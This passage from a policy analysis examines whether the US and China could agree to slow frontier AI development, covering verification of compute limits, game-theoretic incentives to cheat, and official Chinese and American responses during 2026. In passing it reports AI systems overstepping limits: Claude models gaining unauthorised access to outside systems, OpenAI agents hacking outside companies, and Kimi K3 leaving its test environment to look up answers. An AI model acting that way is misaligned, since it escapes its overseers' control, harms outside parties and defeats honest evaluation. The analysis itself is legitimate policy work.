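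Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, so a team working with a few hundred chips could escape detection by all these methods. They also warn that even perfect compliance with a technical limit doesn't prove that the limit makes anyone safer.

A crude rule is much easier to verify than a subtle one. If the two countries agreed in a hurry, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily, because nobody could yet tell permitted work from forbidden work inside a running data centre. This would be very expensive, and companies with customers to serve would oppose it. The tools the July letter asks for would mainly make an agreement cheaper, which may determine whether either government could accept one.

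### Cheating, algorithms and second place

Sceptics expect cheating, and in a prisoner's dilemma they are right to. With the payoffs in the first column, a country gets 3 if it keeps the deal, 4 if it cheats undetected, and 2 if inspectors catch it and the deal collapses. Keeping the deal is therefore the better choice only if the chance of detection is above one half, which is demanding but far from certainty. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat, and inspections reassure each that the other isn't racing.

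Detection also has to come in time, but a small hidden stock of chips would take a while to matter. If China hid a tenth of its AI chips and progress were proportional to compute, a year of cheating would yield about five weeks of normal progress. The real figure would probably be higher, because researchers would reserve the hidden chips for the most useful experiments. Even so, a six-month lead would give America time to notice and respond. China has no such lead, so each month of undetected American cheating would leave it further behind. China therefore has the stronger reason to insist on strict inspections, although the American debate is nearly always about whether China would cheat.

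**Better algorithms** are harder to deal with. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs above a fixed amount of compute. The paper acknowledges that better methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep capabilities from rising. The paper suggests that experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best with less compute. Eventually the limit would cover machines owned by thousands of universities and businesses, and verification would become far more intrusive.

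An agreement could also restrict the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan people's requests to AI models for banned research, and reviewing training data for forbidden improvements. It builds on a proposed agreement that would locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips. Cheats would be tempted to use the monitored data centres, where most of the compute would be, but would risk exposure by doing so. These checks would be more effective now that AI does so much of the research, because a model's work leaves records, unlike a conversation between two scientists. They would also mean reading a huge amount of private and commercial material.

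A small group with a good idea and a few hidden chips could still make progress. But new ideas usually need testing at scale to show whether they work, so the group would move much more slowly than a laboratory does today. Such slow progress may be acceptable under an agreement meant to last five years, but it probably isn't over several decades unless researchers use the time to find reliable ways to control the systems that such a group might build.

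Salib's concern about second place partly depends on what the two countries agree to limit. Suppose America is six months ahead. If both countries promise to work at half their normal pace, the gap never closes and China gives up its chance to lead. If they instead agree not to build anything more capable than today's best American model, China can catch up in six months at its normal pace, and the two are then equal for as long as the deal lasts.

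China would prefer the ceiling, and America the limit on speed. Amodei's plan is closer to a limit on speed, since it keeps America's lead and the chip controls. Plan A would give Chinese laboratories American methods by publishing all AI research, which would make it easier for China to accept but harder to get through the US Senate. A compromise could combine a ceiling that rises slowly as safety research advances with chip controls that ease gradually as long as inspectors find nothing wrong. America would still be giving up a lead it might otherwise keep, and it has reason to do so only if its leaders think AI above the ceiling is more dangerous to them than a China that is America's equal in AI.

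## How Beijing has responded to calls to slow down

The harshest Chinese replies to the 2026 calls to slow down came from newspapers and scientific advisers. The people who can commit the government said much less, and some of their remarks were about other subjects. The difference matters because premise 5 of the China argument, that no agreement could make both sides slow down, is about what the two governments would sign.

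### Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the sound governance of AI. Qi presents this as a reply to the "slow down" narrative. But Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), which the same newspaper published a day later, reports that Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. If that version is right, the ministry was objecting to China being called a threat and had not yet said anything about pace.

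On 15 September the ministry asked for a "balanced approach" and broad international cooperation, according to CGTN's *China calls for global AI governance framework amid rapid advances* (2026), but that wording could describe almost any policy.

Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, used language closer to that of people who want to slow AI down. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, in a Newsweek interview published on 30 September, that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race. The AI company staff who signed the July letter had also asked for the ability to brake. Xie did not say what the brakes would act on or who would apply them, so he may have meant only safety rules in general.

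When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He has told Chinese officials much the same. A government could pursue that aim by slowing down, testing models or funding safety research, and Xinhua's account does not indicate which Xi would prefer.

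### The state broadcaster's conditions

On 30 August, before Amodei's essay, a social media account called Yuyuantantian set out terms for the AI talks that the two governments were planning. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster, CCTV, and often signals official thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It made two demands:

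1. The participants must separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", and must draw the line together.
2. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

The first demand is mostly about chips. Washington decides by itself that selling advanced chips to China is a security matter, and deciding this jointly would give Beijing a say.

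The second argument has some force, because the American testing framework is voluntary and secret. But it would also embarrass Beijing if anyone applied it to China, which has no binding rule of its own on the dangers of frontier AI.

Three weeks later, Beijing held its first round of AI talks with Washington without insisting on either demand. Washington had still not made its testing framework binding. Chinese officials may not have considered the talks substantive, or they may have meant the demands as a starting point for negotiation.

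### The Global Times on containment

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the People's Daily, often takes a harsher tone than the ministry. Within a week of Amodei's essay, it published several articles attacking the call to slow down, mostly by quoting academics and analysts.

The paper's central charge is that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Amodei made this charge easier to support by asking for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay. But a company that only wanted to hold China back could have asked for those measures without proposing limits on itself.

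The second charge is that the leading companies have a commercial motive. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that they want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits while smaller rivals struggle. The Global Times also noted that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. These criticisms are common in the United States too, and the newspaper quoted Trump's adviser David Sacks in support.

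Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, raised the objection that matters most for diplomacy, which is that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). His concern is that China would be kept in second place, and Peter Salib had predicted that this concern would stop China from signing a pacing deal.

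Chen acknowledges in the paper that AI is dangerous, citing Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents. Chen argues that whoever wins an AI race will still face the same risks.

One of the paper's predictions, made by the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua in September, was that no company would actually slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run, and OpenAI said it had slowed its internal work and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These sacrifices are small, so a Chinese reader could reasonably remain unimpressed.

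### Advisers, companies and scientists

On 2 December, two days after Amodei's second essay and a similar one by Sam Altman, several senior Chinese experts debated the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of the debate. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

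These people are advisers and scholars who cannot bind the government, despite Kanchwala's headline. Gao sits on the committee, so his view is a fair guide to the advice Chinese leaders hear.

Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. If that includes AI that builds its own successors, he would restrict the work that Amodei most wants to slow. If it means only a model that departs from its designers' intentions, the rule might not apply until something had already gone wrong.

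Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. A regulator that wants to restrict only the dangerous systems has to recognise them first. If it can't, it must either allow all systems or slow down more of them than Gao would like.

Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry that is strict about safety and still innovates. But aviation rules do cause delays. A new type of aircraft can't carry passengers until it passes regulators' tests, and in March 2019 China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The American grounding lasted 20 months. An AI regulator with those powers would slow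 the industry whenever the evidence was bad enough, which is close to what many supporters of pacing want.

Chinese company heads have less political authority than Gao but more control over what their laboratories train. Their plans, such as Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model, are only indirect evidence of how they would answer Amodei, but most suggest that they do not intend to slow down.

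Chinese support for slowing AI development is clearest among senior scientists. In 2025, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence that is stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. The ban would also apply equally to every country, so a Chinese scientist could support it and still object, without contradiction, to a plan that keeps America ahead.

### What the two governments have agreed

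Talks between the governments have gone on alongside these arguments. The table compares what each side said about the four best-documented meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | What AI may do before the decision, and how to check |
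| Bessent and He Lifeng, September 2026 | A "very successful" meeting | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges | Which AI incidents threaten national security |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue (meaning AI in general) and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
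| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must stay under human control | Which military decisions, and how much involvement |

The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the clearest of Beijing's responses because both governments published it in nearly the same words. It required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The statement still allows AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, so a president with ten minutes to decide could keep formal control while relying almost entirely on a computer.

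Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China would work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). Lin did not say what the consensus was or when the leaders had reached it. He probably meant the May summit, but his remark shows only that Beijing wanted credit for some understanding on AI.

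Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met over the weekend of 19 September to prepare for the next summit. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) give the two sides' accounts. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

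China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Including AI in the trade consultations puts it in front of very senior people, but on the same agenda as tariffs. It also means the American in charge is Bessent, who had said twelve days earlier that the United States couldn't pause.

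Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which nearly match, but Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still calls it AI.

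A larger gap is that the two sides have not defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies in July if none of the companies was Chinese, or whether Beijing would have had to report that Kimi K3 had left its test environment to look up answers. Without a definition, each government can decide that its own accidents don't qualify. Gong proposed in Hong Kong that the two sides agree on what an AI accident is and which ones they must report.

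The two governments also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two leaders getting along.

Before the **Shenzhen** meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The result he announced afterwards was about weapons. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding in at least three ways:

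- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved

These versions would have very different effects. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the third version allows it because a human started the operation, while the first forbids it unless someone is involved in choosing the targets.

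Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. The understanding covers more than the Lima statement did, but Beijing has not confirmed it in writing, and the only public evidence for it is an interview with one American official.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that export controls on chips remained a major disagreement after the meeting. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day.

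It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange on AI took place. According to a South China Morning Post report that Kanchwala summarises, Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reluctance in Washington

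American officials have been at least as reluctant as Chinese ones to go beyond talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Beijing wants something closer to what Kratsios rejects. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo was asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with the United States was enough for governing AI worldwide, and said the UN should be the main channel. China has also founded its own AI organisation. A deal between only the two governments would avoid this disagreement, and Guo said China was willing to continue the bilateral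 talks.

Trump's position is less clear. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the state visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down such calls "despite Xi summit progress". He had already agreed to a dialogue with China about AI's risks, so he was presumably rejecting something more ambitious. In November he reportedly reached the understanding on military decisions. He seems willing to accept arrangements that would not weaken the US position in the AI race, but not those that might.

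### Whether Beijing has refused a joint slowdown

The Chinese replies to Amodei are weaker evidence for premise 5 than they seem, because his plan would keep American companies ahead and the chip controls in place. A government that prefers racing to permanent second place would refuse such a plan in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the refusal isn't evidence of which game Beijing thinks it is in.

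America would probably refuse too if it were behind. Someone would have to offer Beijing a mutual slowdown to find out whether it would accept. The offer could be, for example, a common ceiling on capabilities, or relief from chip controls in exchange for inspections. None of the published agreements of 2026 contains such an offer, and the American government's stated policy is to stay ahead.

Gao's statement is better evidence for premise 5, because he objects to general limits on AI progress, not just to America's terms. If Xi agrees with him, even a fair pacing deal is unlikely. But Xi hasn't said that he agrees, and his ambassador has talked about brakes on AI.

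A working incident channel is weak evidence that a deal on the pace of AI development is coming. Two countries can keep a hotline open while both develop AI as fast as they can. They only have to answer it and be reasonably honest in an emergency, whereas an agreement on pace would require each to give up progress and let the other verify it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months, but the first limits on their long-range missiles took another nine years.

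If the two governments fail to agree on what an AI incident is, that would be more informative than if they succeed, because they would then be unlikely to agree on which training runs to allow. If they do agree, and then share what they learn from accidents, they might come to see the danger in the same way, which is necessary for a joint slowdown.

Each side's reluctance to slow down also gives the other a reason not to. Even in a stag hunt, where both sides do best by cooperating, Chinese leaders have little reason to slow down if they hear Bessent say that America can't pause, and Americans have little reason to if they read Gao's remarks. When American officials cite Chinese unwillingness, they may partly be describing a reaction to their own policy, though Chinese advisers could want rapid development whatever Washington said.

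Premise 5 looks sound as a forecast for the next few months, since neither government is asking the other to slow down. But that is far from enough evidence to show that no agreement *could* make them slow down. Washington could easily test this claim by asking Beijing in Miami whether it would discuss a common limit with inspections on both sides. It could also make its safety and audit rules binding on American companies, which would meet the broadcaster's second demand. If Beijing still refused to discuss pace after both steps, the case for premise 5 would be much stronger.
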